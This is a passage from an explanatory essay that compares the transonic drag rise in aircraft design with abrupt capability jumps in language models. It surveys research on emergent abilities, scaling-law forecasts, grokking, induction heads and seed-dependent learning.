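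The first drag rises came as a surprise, but theory then predicted the speeds at which later ones would start. This was still valuable because each new shape needed its own prediction, and designers could now look for shapes with weaker suction before running high-speed tunnel tests. Stack reported that the engine cowling on most American aircraft of about 1940 had a critical speed of 432 miles per hour at 25,000 feet, and that a newer shape had raised it to 593.

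Another prediction at the Volta conference went further beyond the available evidence. Adolf Busemann, a German aerodynamicist, argued that sweeping a wing back would delay the drag rise, because the rise depends on the part of the airflow at right angles to the wing's front edge. On a wing swept by 45 degrees and flying at Mach 1, that part is only about Mach 0.7. Kirkman recounts that Hubert Ludwieg began preparing a test in Göttingen in 1939 with two models that had the same airfoil section, one straight and one swept by 45 degrees. At high subsonic speed, drag rose noticeably on the straight wing but not on the swept one. Busemann's argument also implied that a wing swept forward should do about as well as one swept back, and tests of Ludwieg's second set of models largely confirmed this.

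Busemann's theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but it is less reliable for exact values. Eighty years after the idea was proposed, Timothy Takahashi and colleagues found that the classical formulas did not predict the onset of shock waves on swept wings well enough to inspire confidence. Kirkman's thesis grew out of their work.

### Between the crossing and the climb

The calculation gives the critical Mach number, but designers care more about the drag-divergence Mach number, at which drag starts to rise steeply. San Diego State University says this is typically 0.05 to 0.08 higher, which would put the steep rise on the NACA 0012 at about Mach 0.79 to 0.82.

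In all the measurements, drag climbs at a higher Mach number than the crossing, but the gap varies between tests. Stack photographed the first signs of a shock on this airfoil at Mach 0.764. At 0.835 the shock was fully formed and drag was rising sharply, and at 0.893 the drag coefficient was many times its low-speed value. The 1973 tests, made in a different tunnel, showed a marked rise in drag above 0.75.

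Sonic flow alone causes little drag. Just above the critical Mach number, the supersonic pocket is small and the shock at its end is weak. Stack noted that in a few experiments air had slightly exceeded the speed of sound without forming a shock. Drag climbs steeply once the shock is strong enough to add substantial drag itself or to make the boundary layer separate from the wing. How soon that happens depends on the shape of the wing behind the point of strongest suction and on the state of the boundary layer, neither of which is included in the crossing calculation.

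On an aircraft, the wing and fuselage each speed up the air around the other, so the combination can have a lower critical Mach number than either part alone. An engineer who had tested only the wing would therefore have overestimated the aircraft's critical Mach number. Stack reported that designers could remove most of this effect by reshaping the fuselage near the wing.

Engineers now often estimate drag divergence with Korn's relation, a rule of thumb:

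Mdd = K − t/c − CL/10

Here t/c is the thickness of the wing as a fraction of its chord, CL is the lift coefficient, and K is a constant that depends on the family of wing sections. K is about 0.87 for conventional sections and about 0.95 for supercritical ones. At zero lift, the relation gives Mach 0.75 for the NACA 0012, a conventional section that is 12 percent thick, and would give Mach 0.83 for a supercritical section of the same thickness.

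Designers developed supercritical sections by working on the gap directly. Becker writes that in the late 1950s researchers at Langley tended to regard the subsonic jet transport as a finished achievement and turned to supersonic ones. Richard Whitcomb nevertheless found a substantial improvement. Mason attributes Whitcomb's success partly to a new kind of wind tunnel with slots in its walls, which greatly reduced the interference that had made earlier results near the speed of sound completely wrong.

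The top of a supercritical wing is flatter than usual, and the rear part curves downward to make up the lost lift. Air over the flat part still becomes supersonic, but it doesn't accelerate as much, so the shock is weaker and farther back. An aircraft with such a wing can cruise above its critical Mach number with little extra drag. Passing that number still means that some of the air over the wing has reached the speed of sound, as it did in 1935. But an engineer who predicted the drag rise by adding the gap typical of older wings to the critical Mach number would expect it at too low a Mach number. A good precursor can therefore become a less accurate warning when people change what follows it.

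### How large the rise would be

Theory was much less help in predicting the size of the rise. The theory behind the Prandtl–Glauert rule leaves out friction, and without friction or shocks a wing section has no drag, so, as Stack pointed out, the theory gives zero drag at every Mach number. It can predict pressures fairly accurately, and so where sonic flow begins, but it is useless for predicting the drag that designers were worried about.

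The full equations were known but too hard to solve. At low speed, the terms that Prandtl and Glauert dropped are small compared with the ones they kept. Near Mach 1, the multiplier (1 − M²) is close to zero, so the dropped terms are no longer negligible. These terms make the equations nonlinear, so doubling a disturbance no longer doubles its effect, and solutions for simple shapes can't be added together. Different rules also apply to the air inside and outside the supersonic pocket, and the position of the pocket's edge has to be calculated as part of the solution. Anderson writes that the equations for speeds between about Mach 0.8 and 1.2 could not be solved until the 1970s, when researchers solved them numerically on large computers.

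For a while this hardly mattered. Stack wrote in about 1940 that the flow above the critical speed was complicated and quite interesting but not yet of great practical importance, because designers could usually find shapes that kept an aircraft below it. They needed to know only the speed at which the drag rise began. Anyone who wanted to fly through the rise also had to know how large it was, to work out how much thrust the aircraft would need.

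In 1946, the aerodynamicist Allen Puckett gave a Caltech alumni seminar an estimate of the drag on an imaginary fighter that weighed about 10,000 pounds and had a conventional wing, 9 percent thick. At sea level, the drag grew slowly until about Mach 0.8, or 600 miles per hour, and then rose steeply. An engine of the day might produce 3,000 to 4,000 pounds of thrust, which was ample at lower speeds but would limit the aircraft to about 650 miles per hour. At 35,000 feet, where the air is much thinner, the drag at each Mach number was a little over a quarter of its sea-level value.

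Puckett drew two curves for the wing's drag between Mach 0.9 and 1.3, an optimistic one and a higher one that he thought real wings might match or even exceed. He could not narrow the range by testing. A wind tunnel model disturbs the air between itself and the tunnel walls. Near Mach 1 this disturbance becomes so large that only a very small model gives usable results, and Puckett noted that the largest permissible size falls to zero at exactly Mach 1. There were no really reliable tunnel tests between about Mach 0.95 and 1.05.

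### Carrying the steep part too far

Puckett expected total drag to increase very little, and perhaps to fall, from Mach 1 to about 1.3 or 1.4. Since the square rule alone would nearly double the drag between Mach 1 and 1.4, level drag over that range means the drag coefficient falls by about half. He concluded that an engine able to get an aircraft past the drag rise near Mach 1 would need little more thrust to reach Mach 1.5. Top speeds might rise slowly for a while and then jump from 650 or 700 miles per hour to about 1,000.

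Puckett could draw that part of the curve because he had information about flight at supersonic speeds. Bullets and rockets already flew well above the speed of sound, and Jakob Ackeret had developed a workable theory of supersonic flow in the 1920s. According to Anderson, engineers in 1939 knew roughly how the drag coefficient behaved below and above the speed of sound, but not in between. Puckett was interpolating between two known stretches, which is much safer than extrapolating.

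A forecaster with only the subsonic half could easily go wrong. Suppose a wing's drag coefficient doubles between Mach 0.80 and 0.85, and the forecaster assumes it will keep doubling every 0.05. The forecast is then 16 times the Mach 0.80 value at Mach 1 and 256 times at Mach 1.2. The real coefficient peaks near Mach 1, at something over ten times its low-speed value on some older shapes, and is usually falling by Mach 1.2. An engineer who forecast slight growth from low-speed drag would have been too low, but the doubling forecast is too high by a much larger margin.

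The Prandtl–Glauert rule multiplies a wing section's low-speed pressure coefficients by 1/√(1 − M²), which is 2.3 at Mach 0.9, 7.1 at Mach 0.99 and infinite at Mach 1. The theory gives a wing section zero drag, so the rule does not predict infinite drag at the speed of sound, although popular accounts sometimes say it does. The predicted suction does become infinite, but the rule breaks down well before that. On the NACA 0012, it would require a pressure below that of a perfect vacuum from about Mach 0.96 upward. A forecaster who checked the result against that physical limit would know that the formula had failed without running any test.

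The term "sound barrier" came from a measured graph, not from this formula. Air & Space quotes Hilton as telling the reporter that a wing's resistance "shoots up like a barrier against higher speed". That fairly described the steep part of the curve he was showing, but the phrase that caught on implied an obstacle at a particular speed.

Howard Wolko, who had worked on the Bell X-2, a later supersonic aircraft, doubted that any serious engineer had ever believed in a sound barrier. He may have been right about drag, since Puckett wrote of "almost a 'drag wall'" at Mach 0.8 but explained in the same article how to get past it. Engineers did worry about control, because shocks could shake the tail or push an aircraft into a dive, and the drag curve could not show whether those worries were justified.

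### Choosing what to extend

Drag is the outcome people care about. Suction is an underlying variable, and it turned out to be better to measure because it leads to the cause of the drag rise. It became useful once engineers had a second curve that showed how much suction was too much. Its smoothness did not make it useful, since drag was smooth too. In AI, a benchmark score or a rate of unwanted behaviour is an outcome, and pretraining loss is one candidate for the underlying variable. A forecaster who can predict loss well but doesn't know what level of loss brings a given ability is like an engineer who can predict suction but doesn't know how much is too much.

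A forecast may also be correct about where a transition starts without showing how large it will be. Jacobs's method could predict the critical Mach number of a new wing to within a few hundredths, when nobody could calculate how high the drag would go. That was enough for a designer who meant to stay below the critical Mach number. AI developers could likewise hold a model below the level at which a dangerous ability is likely to appear. If they intend to go past that level, they also need to estimate how strong the ability will become.

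A forecaster who extends the latest slope will miss the rise before it begins, then expect it to go on indefinitely once it has. The second mistake is the one to watch for with OpenAI's loss figures since February 2026, because a few months of a steeper trend do not show how long it will last.

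## The view that jumps come from scoring and the quantity beneath is smooth

The dispute over sudden abilities in language models began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In it, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tests on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones scored well above it. They called abilities that appeared only in the larger models emergent, and concluded that nobody could have predicted them just by extending the scores of smaller models.

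One of their examples was a benchmark that tested adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which corresponded to a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 needed about thirteen times as much training computation to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers as it did for three-digit ones.

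In another case, flat scores on the Word in Context test had already misled a group of experts. In this test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, so its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and proposed training a different kind of model at a similar size. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance. More scale was enough, but the earlier scores had given no sign of that.

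Wei and colleagues also recognized that scoring might produce some of these jumps, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer and found that it improved even among small models whose scores had not yet begun to rise. They did not think this settled the matter, because it did not show at what model size the scores would rise sharply, and many of the emergent tasks were multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right.

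### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this caveat into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) | Gain in the score, in percentage points, from one more point of p |
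|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.6 |

The same small improvement in p raises the score about 300 times as much at the bottom of the table as at the top. Judged only by the score, the model seems to go abruptly from being unable to do the task to being able to do it. But p improves steadily, so a forecaster who tracks it can estimate in advance when the score will climb.

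Scaling laws connect this to model size. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, an answer of n tokens with an average loss of L has this chance of being perfect:

score = e⁻ⁿᴸ

Halving the loss therefore replaces the score with its square root. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation halves the loss on these tokens, starting from p = 0.5. The score rises from 0.001 to 0.03, then 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65. The first two models look like failures and the next three look like a breakthrough, even though the loss halved at each step.

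A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a true success rate of 0.001 has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, and a model with six times that success rate will often score zero too.

To test this explanation, Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make an answer correct. The sharp rise became a smooth one. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that larger models got more and more of the digits right. The researchers also used more test questions and found that small models with apparent scores of zero sometimes succeeded.

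Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples. If emergence came from the models, it should appear under many different scoring rules. It appeared under at most five of the 39 preferred rules, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92 percent of cases. In the third test, they produced "emergence" on purpose by taking image-processing networks that improved smoothly with size and counting only results above a high cutoff. The networks then seemed to acquire their abilities suddenly.

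This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump and that it created many of the published ones, but weaker evidence that it created all of them. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric, but the paper's claim was narrower and concerned particular tasks and families of models. The independence assumption is also a simplification, because a model that hasn't learned to carry in addition will get several digits wrong together. When errors cluster like this, the whole answer is right more often than p¹⁰ implies. A forecast that assumes independence may therefore get the shape of the curve right but be wrong about where it climbs.

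For anyone who needs the whole output to be correct, the jump from 0.03 to 0.42 is real, however smoothly p rose. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a computer attack that is 90 percent correct usually fails. The argument does improve the chance of anticipating the jump. According to Quanta Magazine, though, other scientists objected that it was still incomplete, because the paper did not explain how to predict when a given score would jump.

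### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI gave the best answer to that objection in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which described two forecasts made before the model finished training. For the first, engineers fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The constant stands for the part of the text that no model could predict. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

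The second forecast was of an ability, measured by GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval. This is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a solution passes if the code runs correctly on hidden tests. OpenAI made the forecast from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The engineers worked with the logarithm of the pass rate rather than the pass rate itself. They averaged the logarithm across problems and found that the average, with its sign reversed, fell roughly as a power law. The same happens in the ten-token example, where a score of e⁻ⁿᴸ has a negative logarithm of nL. If the loss L follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the score does too.

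The forecast worked well on most of the problems, which the engineers had sorted into six levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than they expected on the easiest group. They also left out the fifteen hardest problems, which matters more for judging the method. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so every small model has to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore can't forecast abilities that small models never show, and these are often the ones that worry people most. The same report described a reasoning test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

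In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues measured pass rates so small that a test with a fixed number of tries would often record them as zero. They kept drawing answers from a model until it succeeded. A model with a pass rate of 0.001 needs about 1,000 tries for one success and about 10,000 for ten, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. This takes a lot of compute, but far less than training a large model. They used the method to forecast the coding performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, and the forecast was off by 0.05 percent. However, even with this finer measurement, the pass rate on some tasks still rose faster than any ordinary scaling law would allow.

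Both of these methods need a family of models that differ only in scale, and few people outside the large companies can afford to train one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, instead uses standard benchmark scores from about 100 public models by many developers. A few underlying factors explained most of the differences between the models. Some developers needed more computation than others to reach the same level on these factors, but the factors predicted performance on harder tasks in much the same way for all of them.

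On several supposedly emergent tasks, performance plotted against the factors followed an S-shaped curve, and the authors could predict the stronger models' results from the weaker ones. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler tests. But it is hard to predict where an S-shaped curve will rise when all the available points lie on its flat lower part, because curves that climb soon or much later fit those points about equally well. A forecast therefore needs at least a few weaker models whose performance has already started to climb.

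The smooth quantity can be hard to see. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The results depended most on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as how fast each model adjusts its parameters. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 it was too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but forecast poorly, and with 256 it forecast accurately.

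Small models suffer most from this problem because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A bend in a curve through a handful of small models may therefore be due only to one badly trained model. This favours the smooth view, since irregular data can hide a regular law. It also makes forecasting harder, and Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating even a well-measured loss compounds small errors.

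### When the wrong answers matter

Performance on multiple-choice tests has proved surprisingly hard to forecast, even though it should be easy when the answer is often a single letter. In 2024, Schaeffer and a larger group traced the reason by following the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to its final score.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the right answer tends to grow predictably with scale. But the grader of a multiple-choice question compares only the listed options and checks which one the model rates highest, so the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

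Suppose a model gives 1 percent of its probability to the right option and 1.2 percent to a wrong one, so it gets the question wrong. A larger model gives the right option 3 percent. It gets the question right if the wrong option has risen to 2 percent, but still gets it wrong if that option has risen to 4 percent. The loss on the right answer falls from 4.6 to 3.5 in both cases, so a forecaster who could predict that loss perfectly still would not know which case to expect.

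Schaeffer's group found, across five model families and twelve benchmarks, that each step in the calculation weakened the statistical link with scale. They suggested that forecasters might recover some of that link by fitting scaling laws to the wrong answer options too. This is sensible and keeps the idea that the underlying quantity is smooth. But forecasters must then predict several quantities and the small differences between them, whereas the ten-token example required predicting only one.

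In a 2025 count that Lourie and colleagues cite, test scores scaled reliably on as few as 39 percent of tasks. That figure applies to the tasks and fits in the count, so it is not the chance that a forecast of some new ability will succeed. Still, it is a poor record for a forecasting method that someone might rely on without checking. The 2025 work also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Other researchers have found scores that jump, get worse with scale, or fall and then recover. Lourie and colleagues read the research as showing that a better metric reduces this irregularity but does not eliminate it.

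### Abilities that appear at a given loss

If scoring rules caused all the jumps, a smooth rule should remove them. Du and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They tested versions of their models saved at intervals during training and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size.

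They used three scoring rules. Accuracy gives each question one if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. The second rule records the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can change by any amount. The third, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If the model moves five percentage points to the right answer, taken equally from the others, the score improves to about 0.65. A gradual gain in knowledge should therefore show up in the last two scores long before accuracy changes much.

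All three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to change. Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. Similarly, plotting the logarithm of a wing's drag coefficient changes the curve's shape, but the curve still bends upward where the shock becomes strong.

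A forecaster who holds the smooth view has to name the smooth measure beforehand. After a jump, a defender of the view can say that some finer measure was improving all along, which may be true, but this reply is available whatever the data look like. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a continuous metric does not settle the issue by itself, because scores must also be compared with what the task requires and what guessing would achieve. A model's probability of giving the right answer may rise smoothly from 1 to 3 percent without improving its result on the exam.

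A loss threshold could still help forecasting, much as Jacobs's second curve did for wings by showing how much suction was too much. Once developers know from one model the loss at which an ability appears, they can predict when another model will reach it. Research that Lourie and colleagues describe supports this. Models trained on the same data had equal abilities when their loss was equal, even if they differed in size, design and training settings. But some model has to cross the threshold before developers can know where it is. Du and colleagues found theirs by looking at models that had already passed it, whereas Jacobs could calculate his from the physics of air.

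OpenAI's recent figures have the same limitation. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the company measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those losses, a model gives the actual next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not say which abilities they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on this scale.

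Pretraining loss is an average over a wide variety of text, so it can fall smoothly even when one skill improves suddenly. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular skill, and a model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on each of them falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average falls by only 0.0045. That is about a fifth of the yearly decline that Cotra and Denain measured in OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2026, and it would be too small to notice on the company's graph. Smooth average loss is therefore compatible with the abrupt learning that researchers have observed within single training runs.

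### Training that the loss does not register

Until about 2024, a forecaster could assume that a model with lower pretraining loss would usually be more capable. Reasoning training weakened that assumption. Developers used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering, rewarding correct final answers. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this later stage.

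The clearest case is the pair that Lorica compared, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, a reasoning model released the following year with about the same pretraining loss. Lorica gives their scores as 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's own table has o3 slightly lower, at 147, with a range of about 145 to 149. An ECI point has no natural meaning, but the gap can be compared with earlier progress. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 128 thirteen months later. By Lorica's figures, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 was 22 points, more than ten times that gain.

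Other models show the same pattern. Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability, on the ECI and other measures, with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have improved by about 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. And thezvi notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, before it began to fall much faster in 2026.

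Some of that flatness could come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and thezvi warns that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a new tokenizer can raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is more reliable because both came after the change.

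The ten-token calculation suggests how reasoning could raise scores so much without improving the base model's predictions. If a solution has ten steps in place of the ten tokens, and the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole solution 35 percent of the time. If training then teaches it to check its work and correct nine out of ten mistakes, it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the whole solution right 90 percent of the time.

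A smooth quantity may still lie underneath, such as the success rate per step after all training is complete. Ruan and his co-authors' observational method might detect it, since it starts from the test results of finished models. A forecaster who chose pretraining loss in 2023 because of the GPT-4 predictions would have been tracking the wrong quantity. The choice was reasonable at the time, and the forecaster could not have seen the mistake in the loss curve.

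In a December 2026 note, which Techkoll summarises, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that, besides loss, models differ in how much their results improve when they write more output tokens before finishing. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. This is a hypothesis, and a forecaster who wanted to use it would need to measure the skill separately and find out whether it also improves smoothly.

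## The view that some jumps are real and the earlier curve does not locate them

Some abrupt changes have a cause inside the model, although a steep score curve can also come from the scoring rule, as the ten-token example showed. Researchers have examined the inner workings of small models and found that results on unfamiliar questions improved sharply when the models began to compute their answers in a new way. Most of these experiments follow one model through training, so they plot results against training steps rather than model size or dates.

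### From memorising to calculating

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to zero after 96, like the hours on a clock. Each number appeared only as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

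Within 1,000 steps the network got nearly all the training entries right. On the unseen half it showed very little sign of success until about step 100,000, and it neared a perfect score only at about a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking. A strict scoring rule can't explain the delay, because the loss on the unseen entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. A forecaster who tracked the loss instead of the score would have concluded that the network was getting worse.

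The training score did not predict the timing either. In another task, when the network was learning from 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long, yet the network still mastered its training entries in 1,000 to 10,000 steps. On a more complicated operation, networks memorised their training entries but never succeeded on the rest, even with 95 percent of the table. Until they had memorised those entries, they looked just like the networks that later succeeded.

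Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the possible pairs, and solved nearly all the others after about 10,000 passes through its data. It treated each number as an angle. On a clock face with 113 hours, 60 is a turn of 60/113 of a circle and 70 is a turn of 70/113. Together they make 130/113, which ends at the same place as 17/113, so the answer is 17. The network did this at five different rates of rotation and chose the answer consistent with all five. When the researchers removed those five rates, its performance fell to chance, but removing the other rates instead improved it slightly.

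The network first memorised its training pairs. The rotation method then formed while the test score was still low. The test score rose sharply only after weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's parameters during training, had removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, gives an explanation in which the two methods compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted some new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the general method goes back to memorising.

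So the new method developed gradually even though the score rose suddenly, and someone able to measure the method would have had some warning that the score and the loss did not provide. But grokking is an extreme case. When Power and colleagues gave their networks more of the table, the training and test curves stayed closer together, so the long delay partly reflects how little data the networks had.

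### Learning to copy from earlier text

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic reported an abrupt change in ordinary language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and traced it to a particular mechanism. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built in layers, and most layers contain several attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to earlier tokens and passes on information mainly from those with the largest weights.

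An induction head completes a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, and it relies on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later has "Mrs" again. The earlier head has attached to "Dursley" the information that "Mrs" came just before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the token with that information and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared together in training, so the model can't be relying on a memorised list.

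Olsson and colleagues measured how well models use earlier text by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a passage from the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4, the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period, which for the large models was the first one or two percent of training. The change was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve, the only place where the fall in loss sped up.

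Some predictions got worse at the same time. After the change, the models predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" in a sentence that introduced a Mrs Potter, which is the mistake a copying mechanism would produce.

Models with only one layer never went through the change, as expected if the change requires heads in two layers. When the researchers altered the design so that one head could do both jobs, one-layer models also improved abruptly, and deeper ones did so earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from the simplest small models eliminated almost all the benefit of earlier text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar change in a controlled task. The network first learned to guess between the two labels it was shown, then its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as its induction heads formed.

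The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) for each large model, and did not test the effect of removing heads from them. They acknowledged that some other change at the same time might have produced both the induction heads and the improvement.

An abrupt change during training also need not produce a jump on the other two axes. Models of very different sizes went through this change at about the same point and ended with a difference of about 0.4. A graph of this measure against size for finished models would be almost flat from two layers upward.

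### The attention pattern as a bottleneck

In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues showed in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* how an abrupt change during training can appear as a jump when results are plotted against model size. They used five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs, each with a different random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the model's starting parameters.

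They tested four simple abilities: repeating a string of characters, finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out that when Mary and John are together and John hands over a drink, Mary receives it. In the string task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all twenty models of the two largest sizes did. The training step at which models first succeeded varied between seeds but was earlier, on average, in larger models. Every Pythia model stops training at step 143,000. If an ability would tend to appear only after that step in small models but appears before it in large ones, a graph of finished models will show it missing below a certain size and present above.

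Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct token, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create these jumps. The probability stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. But for most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the rise may have been gradual within that gap.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They gave both the same text, then replaced the attention pattern of one head in the earlier model with the pattern from the later model, leaving the earlier model's parameters unchanged. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer. With the later patterns in all 16, the earlier model recovered most of the difference. It could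 already do most of the task and mainly lacked attention patterns that picked out the relevant parts of the text.

This is good evidence about the cause, but a forecaster could not have used it, because the patterns came from a checkpoint that already had the ability. The patch also made the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier. Different examples of the string task became solvable at different steps, even though the important heads overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance. An average over many examples would therefore rise more gradually than any one of them.

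An artificial puzzle helps explain why the right pattern is hard to find. The model saw 16 bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1s. Knowing two of the three is no better than knowing none, since the third can always reverse the answer. The loss therefore stays level until the model uses all three, then falls at once. Baherwani and colleagues saw long plateaus and sudden drops, and each drop came when the model found the inputs for another output bit. When they pushed its attention toward the correct positions, it learned almost immediately.

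There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Models learned every 8-bit version of the puzzle, but with 32 bits they learned almost none beyond the simplest within 10,000 steps. A flat loss curve looks the same whether the model is about to find the right combination or will never find it. These are puzzles, though, and the Pythia abilities are elementary ones in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models arrive in the same way.

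### Identical training, different outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's performance depends on its random seed. They trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low, although the models differed only in their seeds. In a counting task with 250 seeds, performance jumped suddenly as model size increased for one seed and improved steadily for another. Most published graphs show one model at each size, so the shape of their curves may be partly due to chance.

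Because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, a public model with half a billion parameters, each with different random values in the last attention layer and the output layer. They trained each copy further on a mixture of news and questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, one group stayed near zero while the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, every copy scored at about the guessing level or higher. The groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned the modest skill of answering in the multiple-choice format.

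The copies still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy, but their general training losses formed a single smooth peak. This is in some tension with the finding, mentioned earlier, that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal. That rule may hold for abilities in general but fail for a particular ability near the point where models start to acquire it.

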